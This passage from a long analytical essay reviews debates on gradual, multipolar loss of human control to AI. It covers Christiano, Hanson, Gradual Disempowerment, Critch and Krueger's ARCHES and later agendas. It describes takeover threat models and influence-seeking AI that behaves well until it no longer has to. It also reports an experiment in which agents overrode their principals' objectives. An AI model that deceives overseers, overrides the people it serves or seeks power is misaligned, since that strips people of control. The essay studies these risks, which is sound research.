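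Shulman doubted that the world would stay in this intermediate state for long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. People who had lost the power to do this would soon lose almost everything else. He could imagine a patchwork where AI systems take over the United States and China while humans in Japan keep control of theirs, but he mostly expected one extreme or the other.

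Part of this disagreement comes from how likely each of them thought success was. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the failures he found most realistic were near misses, in which developers had already prevented the most obvious misbehaviour. Someone who expects things to go badly will think first of complete failures. In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

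### Hanson's objection from economics

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, wasn't persuaded by Christiano's replacement for the one-machine story either. He read it as a claim about the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal pays an agent to act for them but can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can often get more out of the arrangement than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call the extra an agency rent.

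Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. Suppose an adviser's decisions are worth 100 to a client, who loses 10 because the adviser slacks off. If an adviser twice as good produces 200 and the client loses 20, the client is left with 180 instead of 90. For better AI to make people worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains, and Hanson knew of nothing in the academic literature to support that. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and their models still produce modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by hiring abler people. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of arguing for it. He added that even a severe problem would not justify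 trying to solve it so long before anyone knew the details.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his story needed enormous rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively richer and give humans, until then the only superpower, a rival. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. People might likewise be richer than before and still lose most of their share of influence over the future, or lose a war. Carlier and Davidson point out that economists' models don't measure these losses, because they happen after the agent has finished the job. A model of shirking at work, for example, doesn't cover an employee who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer.

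This answers Hanson's objection, but it also changes how Part I reads. In the essay, companies eventually turn to manipulation, extortion and theft, which sounds like people becoming worse off, so Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable. They also mentioned Ben Garfinkel's point that since the Industrial Revolution people seem to have relied on more and more proxies, and pursued them harder, while life kept improving. This is some evidence against a version of Part I in which life gets steadily worse, but much weaker evidence against the version in which people get richer and lose control.

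Carlier and Davidson doubted that existing models could settle much. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The models' results depend heavily on detailed assumptions, and most models assume that courts will enforce contracts, which may not be true for very powerful AI. Rents might rise if AI systems do complex work that people can't monitor, or fall if copies of the same system compete for each job.

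Hanson replied that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, and had only said who should bear the burden of argument. He called their complaints generic, because anyone can say of any theory that its assumptions are limited. He is right that a shortage of suitable models is no evidence for Christiano. But his child ruler is the kind of weak principal that economists have hardly modelled, so the thousands of papers he appeals to give little support to his intuition about that case. Carlier and Davidson took up his advice to look for similar strange situations in the past, and suggested studying rulers whose own guards killed them.

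His argument about timing has weakened, because people can now study agency problems in working systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) applies principal-agent economics and the common law of agency to AI systems that already perform online tasks with limited human involvement. In a comment under Hanson's post, a researcher reported a 2023 experiment in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple shopping task. Such conflicts therefore occur, at least in those older models, but one experiment can't show whether the losses outgrow the gains as AI improves, which was Hanson's question.

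### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues including Krueger, gave a fuller account of how people might lose control without any sudden takeover. It begins with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without human work, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true.

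About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaces their labour, that money goes elsewhere. Governments also depend on people, for taxes and for soldiers and police who can refuse an order. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies and has an automated security force needs its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their people. Harmful ideologies have so far been limited by their need for living followers, but AI systems could spread them without any.

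They expect these changes to reinforce one another. For example, citizens who have lost their wages might ask the state to share out the profits from AI, but they would then depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to protect the change. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use the same resources more profitably.

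The outcome is close to that of Part I, and Kulveit and colleagues share Christiano's view that AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively than people do, but they give a different cause. Christiano's police system deceives residents because its goal differs slightly from theirs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people can keep losing control even while every AI system follows its instructions. A company's AI system that raises profits exactly as the board wishes is aligned in Christiano's sense, but it still helps to make workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for the rest of the problem.

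They repeat the claim of neglect, but only as a claim about where effort has gone. They write that discussion of AI risk largely focuses on misuse and on misaligned systems that act abruptly, and that these two scenarios have motivated most of the work on existential risk. They support this with a few examples but no count of the work. Their survey of related work includes Christiano's essay and Critch and Krueger's agenda, and goes back to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, so they aren't claiming that nobody had mentioned a gradual loss of control. Krueger had made a similar complaint in 2020, so the paper isn't independent evidence of neglect. It does show that he still held this view five years later and that new colleagues had come to share it.

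### Replies to "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is probably the most useful critical reply. It treats gradual disempowerment as a helpful way of looking at misalignment and concentrated power, but not as an important risk of its own. To count as one, a scenario would have to work without relying crucially on misalignment, leave all humans powerless instead of putting a few in charge, and be about as plausible as a coup or a power-seeking AI. The author had heard of no scenario that met all three conditions. The most distinctive version, in the author's view, involves moderately misaligned systems that don't seek power. The author thought this version was similar to Christiano's whimper, perhaps with somewhat better alignment, and considered it possible but was not convinced.

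Other readers asked how the last humans would lose control, since shareholders would still own the companies and a politician in a democracy could surely win an election by promising to feed people before building more machines. One of the paper's authors answered that companies and governments, not individuals, build and run most AI. If AI serves those institutions, and they serve people less faithfully than they appear to, aligned AI won't protect people. Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

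The aristocracy lost its power to other people, however, and it is harder to explain why no humans would remain in charge. The paper argues that companies and states that insist on human oversight will lose to competitors that don't. This explanation depends on the competition continuing. A single winner, whether a company, a state or an alliance, could keep people in charge of its machines without losing to a rival. The result might be a tyranny, but some humans would still hold power. Total disempowerment without misalignment therefore seems to require the world to stay multipolar, which makes the paper a better example than Christiano's essay of the danger that the critics of 2019 to 2021 had in mind.

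Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the story on sociological grounds. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the cause of events, while society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down. In his view, people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control could therefore set off major social conflict long before AI was capable of taking over.

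Jedlička overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They consider whether states, markets and culture might keep one another in check, and explain why protest might stop working once a government can use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But a government would need those tools before enough people became angry, and nobody knows which would come first. Jedlička's objection therefore makes a smooth decline seem less likely, though he doesn't claim that the conflict would end well for the people who resist.

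## Critch and Krueger: research on one person and one AI is not enough

Five years before Krueger helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, he and Critch criticized technical safety research in their 2020 report, ARCHES. They wrote that much of the technical work cited as relevant to catastrophic risks from AI was "focussed primarily on single/single delegation", meaning one human handing a task to one AI system.

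Critch and Krueger could see why researchers had started with one person and one AI. That case is easier to think about than one with many of each, and getting an AI system to do what even one person wants was still difficult. Any extinction caused by AI can also be described as AI failing to do what humans wanted, which makes the single/single problem look like the whole problem.

### Four kinds of delegation

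Critch first used these categories in 2018, in a course on AGI safety at Berkeley, because his students kept switching between different kinds of scenario without noticing. He explained this in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about ARCHES.

Suppose a farmer asks an AI system to water her fields. This is single/single delegation. If she also asks a second system to spread fertiliser and a third to sell the harvest, it becomes single/multi delegation. Each system may work well alone, but the watering system may wash away the fertiliser that was just spread.

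In multi/single delegation, all the farmers in the valley share one system that divides up the river. The system can't give all of them as much water as they ask for, so somebody has to decide how much each farmer's wishes count. In multi/multi delegation, every farmer has her own system and they all draw on the same river. The river can run dry even if each system does exactly what its owner wants.

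A "single" human can also be an institution, if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. A farming cooperative would count as long as its members agreed on one policy. This makes it a little harder to count research papers by category.

Critch and Krueger say that people who delegate need to understand the AI system, to tell it what to do, and to take back control if that fails. All three get harder when more people are involved. For example, a farmer may want to know what her neighbour's system is about to do, while the neighbour wants to keep her own business private. In the interview, Critch asked whether a group understands a system if each member does, or only if they can also hold a productive meeting about it.

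To explain how AI could end humanity, Critch and Krueger introduce *prepotent* AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that nobody could stop even if everyone agreed to try. People need breathable air, drinkable water and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines don't, so most large changes that nobody can reverse would eventually kill us.

Critch and Krueger think such a technology could arise from the work of more than one laboratory. In one of their examples, group A runs an AI system that manages machine-learning projects online and would be prepotent if it had one more key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm for anyone to use. A's system learns the algorithm, gains the missing ability and becomes unstoppable. Each group might have tested its own product carefully, but nobody had tried to make the combination safe.

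### The multiplicity thesis

A researcher could accept all this and still want to finish the single/single problem before starting on the others. Critch and Krueger reply that there may not be much time in between. Their *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after one human can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will probably have incentives to share control of it, and its makers or their rivals will have incentives to copy it. They describe four ways this could happen:

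- Outsiders demand a share of control. If one farmer's system could manage the whole river, the town downstream would want a say in it.
- The makers disagree about how to use the system, perhaps because they never expected it to work and so never settled the matter.
- The makers sell copies.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

The thesis would fail if the first powerful system allowed its owner to stop everyone else from building one. Critch granted in the interview that a plan to do this is logically valid but called it politically crazy. He thought people fear concentrated power, so a company planning to take over the world would face dissent from its own staff and pressure from outside. He also said ten laboratories working on a safe takeover would make him nervous, because one of them might wrongly conclude that it had found a safe method. These are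 good reasons not to want such a takeover, but weaker reasons to think nobody will manage it, especially if takeoff is fast.

Copying also makes reliability more important. In his November 2020 post, Critch imagined people performing some AI operation a million times, where a single failure could be disastrous. If each operation is safe with probability p, all of them are safe with probability p^1,000,000, so even a 55% chance of no failures requires p to be about 0.9999994. An error rate that seems negligible in the laboratory could therefore be far too high in widespread use. But the same calculation applies to one company running a million copies, so it doesn't show that having many owners adds to the danger.

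### Whether to prepare in advance

Even if there will be many people and many AI systems, it might be fine to deal with the problems this raises when they come up. On what Critch and Krueger call the optimistic view, people with good single/single tools would find non-technical ways to coordinate, as they have before. For example, in 1987 governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fourteen years after scientists discovered the problem. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have coordinated without a formal hierarchy.

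Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and share prices collapsed. They can also point to the First World War, when commanders had machine guns and mustard gas but had not worked out how these weapons changed war. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which half of all humans, ten years from now, can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution could also speed up, and many people might try to seize power while everything was changing. Critch and Krueger think a sudden spread of powerful AI systems, each serving its own user, could be destabilising in a similar way.

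Critch and Krueger do not say which view is right. They take the precautionary view that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. They present this as a value judgement, not a forecast, because pessimists are most useful when their warnings prevent what they predict.

This is hard to disagree with, partly because it is such a modest claim. Nearly any serious danger deserves some advance thought. ARCHES doesn't say whether the next ten researchers should work on single/single or multi/multi problems, because Critch and Krueger state in the preface that they aren't arguing for any order of priority.

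### The twenty-nine directions

The largest group in Critch and Krueger's own list of research directions is single/single, the category they thought had already taken up most of the field's attention. Of the twenty-nine directions, twelve are single/single, eight are single/multi, five are multi/single and only four are multi/multi.

They did this because they expected discoveries about one person and one system to help with the more complicated cases, and discoveries about those cases to help much less with the simple one. Critch compared single/single delegation to a building material, since you can build a better house if you understand how clay differs from wood. ARCHES therefore calls for widening the research, and most of it does not criticize people who work only on single/single problems.

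The four multi/multi directions differ widely. One is about deciding which resources or abilities should oblige a research group to accept outside oversight. Another would teach AI systems to respect the unwritten terms on which a society operates, and a third would stop people from modifying AI systems in ways that endanger others. The last, human-compatible equilibria, is the most mathematical and is probably the furthest from ordinary alignment research.

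### Human-compatible equilibria

Critch and Krueger begin with the example of Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire companies to get their pages ranked highly by Google. Alice hires one too, at first only for the layout. She falls behind anyway, so she lets it choose the headlines, and eventually it writes all the posts. The company does what she asks each time, but she still loses her role as a writer.

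The same thing might happen to people throughout the economy. A human may be slower than software that could do the same job, or may make worse decisions. People may also be harder to trust because, unlike computers, they can't produce a record of their mental processes for others to inspect. Critch and Krueger want to find roles in which nobody would have much incentive to replace the human.

They make this precise using the game theory concept of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect,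 even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Critch and Krueger take the idea of a *program equilibrium* from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player submits a computer program that plays for them, and each program can read the other. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own after seeing the other's. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who switches to any different program gets at most 1, because the other program will defect, so neither has a reason to switch.

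The difference matters for Alice because outside a Nash equilibrium somebody has an incentive to change what they do, while outside a program equilibrium the incentive is to replace the whole decision-maker.

Checking for exact copies is fragile, because the same program written in another language would fail the test. A better program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs can avoid an endless regress of reasoning about each other's reasoning because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, if you can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", you can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. That reasoning proves the conditional, so the statement is provable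 and the programs cooperate. Critch had published a version of this result in 2019 for programs with limited computing resources.

People aren't programs, so a human-compatible equilibrium uses a program P to model the human H. P and the AI system Q have to be in program equilibrium, and P's play against Q has to predict very accurately how H would play. This would give some assurance that the relationship between the person and the machine is stable, depending on how much everyone trusts the model.

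This was a definition and a suggestion for further work, and Critch and Krueger were frank about how little they had shown. The only example they were sure of was a game that rewards only players who pass an "Are you human?" test, and they wondered whether there were any others. They worried that a program able to reach an equilibrium with Q might have to be very unlike a real person. They also saw that the same mathematics could help AI systems deal stably with one another and badly with us. A company can also often leave the game, for example by finding a customer who doesn't care whether a human is involved.

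Alice's story is still a good example of what Critch and Krueger thought single/single research leaves out, because no system in it disobeys anyone. If the systems had been more obedient, the company would probably have appealed to her more, and she might have handed over the blog sooner.

### Had earlier agendas discussed extinction?

Critch and Krueger also write, at the start of ARCHES, that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. This claim needs a separate test, because an agenda could discuss extinction at length and still consider only one person and one AI.

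Critch and Krueger cite *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which sets out MIRI's technical agenda. MIRI released it that December with a short announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). On the first page, Soares and Fallenstein warn that superintelligent agents would by default have incentives to take resources humanity is using, and would be unlikely to share. Later they say that a misaligned system could cause "catastrophic damage", and imagine one that kidnaps test subjects to cure cancer.

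These warnings are clear but brief. Soares and Fallenstein spend far more space on problems such as how a machine should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said you could pick any page, pretend it was about film recommendations or household robots, and the text would still make sense. He meant this as praise for how well it fitted ordinary research. I doubt the first page can be read that way, but many of the others can.

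So the claim is defensible only because of the words "explicitly" and "at length". Earlier researchers were worried about extinction too, and Critch and Krueger acknowledge that Soares and Fallenstein wrote with similar concerns. The claim also excludes books. Critch agreed that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about existential risk, but it isn't a research agenda.

The 2014 agenda is better evidence for the complaint about single/single delegation. Soares and Fallenstein write that an intelligent agent must learn the preferences of its operators. They raise the possibility that it should instead serve all humans, or all sapient creatures, in a footnote. They do discuss interactions between several machines, and they cite early work on programs that cooperate after proving things about each other. Critch and Krueger later wanted to extend this line of research to humans. But Soares and Fallenstein's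 purpose was to find out what makes one agent's decision good.

Critch and Krueger compared their report with five earlier agendas and concluded that four of them, including one Krueger had co-authored, did not directly address AI systems serving several people. The exception was a 2015 list of research priorities with a section on law and ethics.

### Critch's neglect scores

In November 2020, Critch scored ten existing research areas for helpfulness and neglect, each on a scale of ten. The neglect scores include one for 2015 and a forecast for 2030. "Zero" in his categories means that the simplest version of the problem has no human in it.

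| Research area | Category | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
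| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The neglect scores seem at first to support the complaint. The three areas with more than one human average (7 + 7 + 8) / 3 = 7.3 in 2015 and (3 + 5 + 7) / 3 = 5.0 in 2020, while the four single/single areas (one human and one AI) average (5 + 6 + 5 + 8) / 4 = 6.0 and (1 + 5 + 4 + 6) / 4 = 4.0.

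But Critch's table has several exceptions to the pattern that neglect rises with the number of people and machines, and he called the pattern rough and imperfect himself. Agent foundations, which has no human and only one machine, was the most neglected area in both years, with scores of 9 and 8. Interpretability, which involves one person and one AI, had twice the neglect score of fairness in 2020. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together, scored only 4.

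The table also has only one multi/multi area and no single/multi area. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and a one-point difference between two small groups can't support much of a conclusion.

The scores also mix two of the meanings of neglect. Critch admitted that human-robot interaction was a fairly well-established field, but he gave it a higher neglect score because he wanted nearly everyone in AI to move into it. Based on the field's size alone, he would have given it 4 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, which would lower the single/single averages to 5.75 and 3.75.

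The groups differ more in helpfulness, with the areas involving several humans averaging 7.0 and the single/single areas 4.75. Critch's case for changing what researchers worked on therefore depended more on what he thought would prevent extinction than on how few people worked in each area, much as Christiano had suspected.

### Will companies solve the single/single problem?

Much of the difference in helpfulness comes from preference learning, the research on getting machines to learn what people want. Many alignment researchers considered it central, but Critch gave it 1 out of 10. He argued that companies will pay for this research whether or not anyone is worried about extinction, because they can't sell a powerful AI system that won't do what the customer wants.

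He also thought that progress on single/single alignment might make things worse. Once it works, powerful systems can leave the laboratory and spread through the economy, leaving less time to solve the problems that come with many owners or to negotiate treaties. He recalled feeling similarly in 2011, when he decided that deep learning would probably take off and create a need for alignment work that most AI researchers considered premature. He thought alignment researchers were now making the same mistake by treating work on the next problem as premature.

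Critch thought companies would leave undone whatever was nobody's job in particular. He compared this to a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody checked with the insurer before the appointment. The doctor, the administrator and the insurer all wanted the patient to get treatment, and any of them might have caught the mistake. Critch expected humanity to die from a similar failure on a larger scale.

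His interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that companies already build AI products that serve many people at once, so commerce doesn't produce only single/single solutions. Critch agreed that industry would deal with some multi/multi problems, but he expected it to do so in ways that protect profits rather than prevent extinction.

A harder objection for Critch is that commerce may not solve even the single/single problem. Customers pay for a system that appears to do what they want. If Christiano was right that an influence-seeking system could behave well until it no longer had to, such a system might sell well, and developers would have no commercial reason to investigate further. Critch's low score for preference learning makes sense if useful products require real alignment. If they require only good behaviour under ordinary conditions, safety researchers have more left to do than he allowed.

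### After 2020

Critch repeated the criticism in 2023 with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI. They write in *TASRA* that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risk had so far focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system. They don't count the papers, so their claim adds little to the evidence from 2020.

Russell's agreement is more interesting because his 2019 book had used one human and one machine as a model of all humans and their machines. He later wrote with Critch that this "monolithic view of AI technology is not enough".

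Critch and Russell classify harms by who is responsible for them. They use a decision tree, much as safety engineers do to check that they have covered every way a machine can fail. One branch is for harm from technology that no single institution was mainly responsible for creating. It includes the flash crash, which wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, although people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

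They also tell a story about an algorithm that predicts, from public information, whether someone is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use it too, and investigate the unemployed more closely. Each arrest then teaches the algorithm that it was right. (The same branch contains the Production Web, a story in which automated companies end up threatening everyone.)

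Their remedies are mostly regulatory. Companies might have to report how they use large amounts of computing power, as they already do for controlled substances. This is close to the oversight direction in ARCHES, and it has a weakness that Critch and Krueger had noticed there. Research groups might stay just below the threshold for inspection, much as drivers tend to travel at about the speed limit.

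By then other researchers had begun working on multi-agent problems. In December 2020 Dafoe, Hughes, Bachrach and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a technical agenda on helping people and machines to cooperate. It covers understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and the institutions that support all three. Dafoe, who had called for more social scientists in 2019, was now working with computer scientists on problems they could study.

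*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three types of failure, any of which could affect the farmers in the valley. In *miscoordination*, the AI systems have compatible goals but fail to work together, as when two of them each leave the flood gates for the other to operate. In *conflict*, their goals clash, and each tries to take the river's water before the others can. In *collusion*, they cooperate in a way that harms somebody else. For instance, the systems that sell the harvest might learn to keep the price of grain high at the expense of the people who buy it.

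Critch was already worried about collusion in 2020, which is partly why he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness. Machines that learn to cooperate with one another could also become better at excluding people. Research on how AI systems interact may therefore add to the danger that he and Krueger wanted people to study, and a count of papers on the subject would not show how many add to it and how many reduce it.

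The two agendas are good evidence that someone has since set out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation, but weaker evidence about how many researchers work on them. Dafoe also co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which left most multi/multi failures for others to deal with.

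## Other researchers' accounts, and how reliable the witnesses are

Several other researchers who described AI safety in these years disagreed about what was missing, and at least one thought the field's founders had worried about competition from the start.

### A machine with goals, or a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, complained that studies of superintelligence typically treat an advanced AI system as the mind of a rational agent. He thought real AI was developing as a growing collection of services, such as translation and image recognition, in which agents were an optional product.

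A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to do its job well. But its job ends once it has translated the text, and Drexler saw little to gain from modelling such a system as something with plans for the world's future.

Drexler made a similar argument about self-improvement. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing training algorithms and chips, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate these too. Progress could then become extremely fast across many separate tools, without any one machine rewriting itself. He allowed that a few organisations might still end up with most of the resulting power, though not through one machine's private improvement.

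Drexler wrote that his approach draws attention to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities", which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted. But he disagreed with most of the critics about competition. He accepted that people in markets and battles may have to let AI control tactics because humans react too slowly. He argued that strategy is different because there is usually time for a person to evaluate advice, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority even under severe competitive pressure.

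The business owner in Critch and Krueger's example also kept her authority, since she could presumably have dismissed the company that wrote her blog, so Drexler's argument doesn't rule out the kind of loss that worried them. His account supports the claim that the field concentrated on single agents, but not the claim that it underestimated competition.

### Dangers that people named but hardly analysed

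In January 2019 Richard Ngo attended a conference on beneficial AGI and was struck by how much people's reasons for working on safety differed. He had thought of these reasons as parts of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six separate arguments. The first, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, concerned a machine that maximises the wrong goal and rapidly seizes control.

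Ngo's list already included competition. Under an argument he credited to Christiano, he wrote that companies or countries that slow down to align their AI will lose to those that don't. He added that aligning many agents with many humans is much harder than aligning one agent with one human, because agents that are each fully aligned with somebody may still fight. He published the list a month before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and sixteen months before ARCHES.

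Ngo thought the AI safety community was still confused about the problem it faced. He wanted more descriptions of how people would deploy advanced AI and what could then go wrong, and research agendas that stated which problem they addressed. He didn't think people's differing reasons for worrying about AI discredited the concern. Before nuclear weapons existed, someone could have feared deliberate use, an accident, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and any of these fears would have been reasonable.

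Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, examined the same variety four months later. He argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on a sudden jump in what one AI system can do. Without the jump, it is harder to explain how that system gets far ahead of its rivals, or why people can't learn from the failures of weaker systems. Some newer arguments dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. He also discussed newer arguments that had nothing to do with alignment, which concerned misuse, war between great powers, and the erosion of values through competition.

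Adamczewski described the newer arguments as recently prominent, so he did not think the field was ignoring these dangers. He complained that people generally made these arguments in less detail than the older ones, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated anyone. He also thought the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. Someone who agreed with him could accept that the field had done little work on war or competition and still think it had chosen reasonably.

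One alignment researcher, who summarised Adamczewski's post in a comment, said of the risks unrelated to alignment that "my work doesn't really address any of them". The researcher knew less about these risks and had no idea how likely they were, but said they seemed worth more investigation. The comment is evidence about only one person's work, but that person was in a good position to know.

According to Ngo, Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2018 talk that the case for AI safety must show that people have a feasible way to influence AI's long-term results, as well as that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People may not have had such a way to influence the results of the Industrial Revolution. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he favoured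 expanding work on AI safety and asked for better analysis of the arguments behind it.

Garfinkel's question affects whether multipolar risk deserved more work. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of a later report by Ngo, one participant said that if a single AI system quickly takes over, changing its goals beforehand will matter enormously, but if many generations of AI gradually take over the economy, the effects of any change made now are much harder to predict. A researcher might therefore work on sudden takeover even while considering the gradual kind more likely, because the work has a better chance of making a difference there.

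### An early advocate disagrees

Ngo had also written that it is a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field keeps its conclusions but changes its reasons. A commenter under his list, almost certainly Wei Dai, thought this was unfair to the people involved from the beginning. He said that many of the supposedly newer arguments had appeared in early discussions, and that he and others had wanted a singleton partly because they thought competition in a multipolar world might lead to "unavoidably bad outcomes".

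Among statements that predate the main accusations, this is the most direct denial that the field had overlooked multipolar danger. It also suggests a different reason for the interest in single systems. If early advocates thought a multipolar world was nearly hopeless, they had reason to concentrate on avoiding it and less reason to study how people might live safely in one. They could have taken the danger very seriously and still done almost no research on it.

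The same commenter conceded that people perhaps hadn't written up these arguments clearly, or emphasised them as much as the argument about maximising machines. Ngo apologised for any offence and called himself a newcomer with a very limited view of the field's history. He suggested that newcomers might have brought new arguments, that some of the original advocates might have changed their minds, or that readers might have misunderstood what those advocates emphasised, but he doubted that any one of these explained everything.

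### Conflict as a research topic

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton proposed research on avoiding conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. Clifton worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent *s-risks*, meaning risks of suffering on a cosmic scale.

One of his examples is a dispute between two countries over a territory worth d to each of them. The first would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose c by fighting. On average, war gives the first country pd − c and the second (1 − p)d − c. If both trust a simulator that can work out p, they can let it award the territory at random with those odds instead of fighting, and each avoids losing c. With d = 100, p = 0.6 and c = 20, war gives them 40 and 20 on average, and the random award gives them 60 and 40.

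Such a bargain can fail if the loser of the draw attacks anyway, or if one side conceals how strong its army is. Neither problem requires an AI system to disobey its owner. Clifton wanted to know whether AI would make it easier to keep these bargains, for instance because two programs can inspect each other in ways that two governments can't.

Clifton wrote that much of the existing research on long-term AI safety was about scenarios with agent-like systems, but that cooperation could also fail among people with narrow but powerful tools. He acknowledged that research on multi-agent AI was not new and that machine-learning researchers were increasingly interested in cooperation. The claim of neglect that accompanied his agenda was also fairly narrow, since the Center on Long-Term Risk said it was presenting the most important, tractable and neglected technical directions for reducing s-risks.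 A topic can be neglected by that standard even if it gets as much attention as someone mainly worried about extinction would want.

One reviewer of Clifton's agenda agreed that he was working on neglected problems, but expected other technical safety research to do more good unless preventing vast suffering mattered far more than preventing extinction.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and others, argued more broadly that much AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual agents and that it was time to work on social intelligence too. This claim was about AI research as a whole, most of which had nothing to do with extinction, so it is weak evidence about what safety researchers chose to work on. The paper also noted that several areas of AI were already producing work relevant to cooperation.

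### What the witnesses could see

Much of the discussion was private. Drexler wrote his report as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to conversations in the AI safety community. Anyone who had read only published work by the end of 2018 would have missed most of a two-year argument about whether superintelligence had to be an agent. A commenter on Adamczewski's post guessed that others had already discussed it privately, and was discouraged from responding because any objection might already have been raised.

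The witnesses also saw different periods. Ngo could report what people said at a conference in 2019 but had to rely on others for what the founders had thought. The commenter who corrected him remembered the early discussions, though memories of who worried about what are hard to check after a decade or more.

Critch had worked at both MIRI and CHAI and also spoke to ordinary computer scientists, which gave him a wider view than most. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he guessed that at least 30% of researchers at a major machine-learning conference would not dismiss the idea that AI could end humanity. He thought the figure would have rounded to zero six years earlier. He called this a very rough impression, based on people polite enough to discuss the subject with him.

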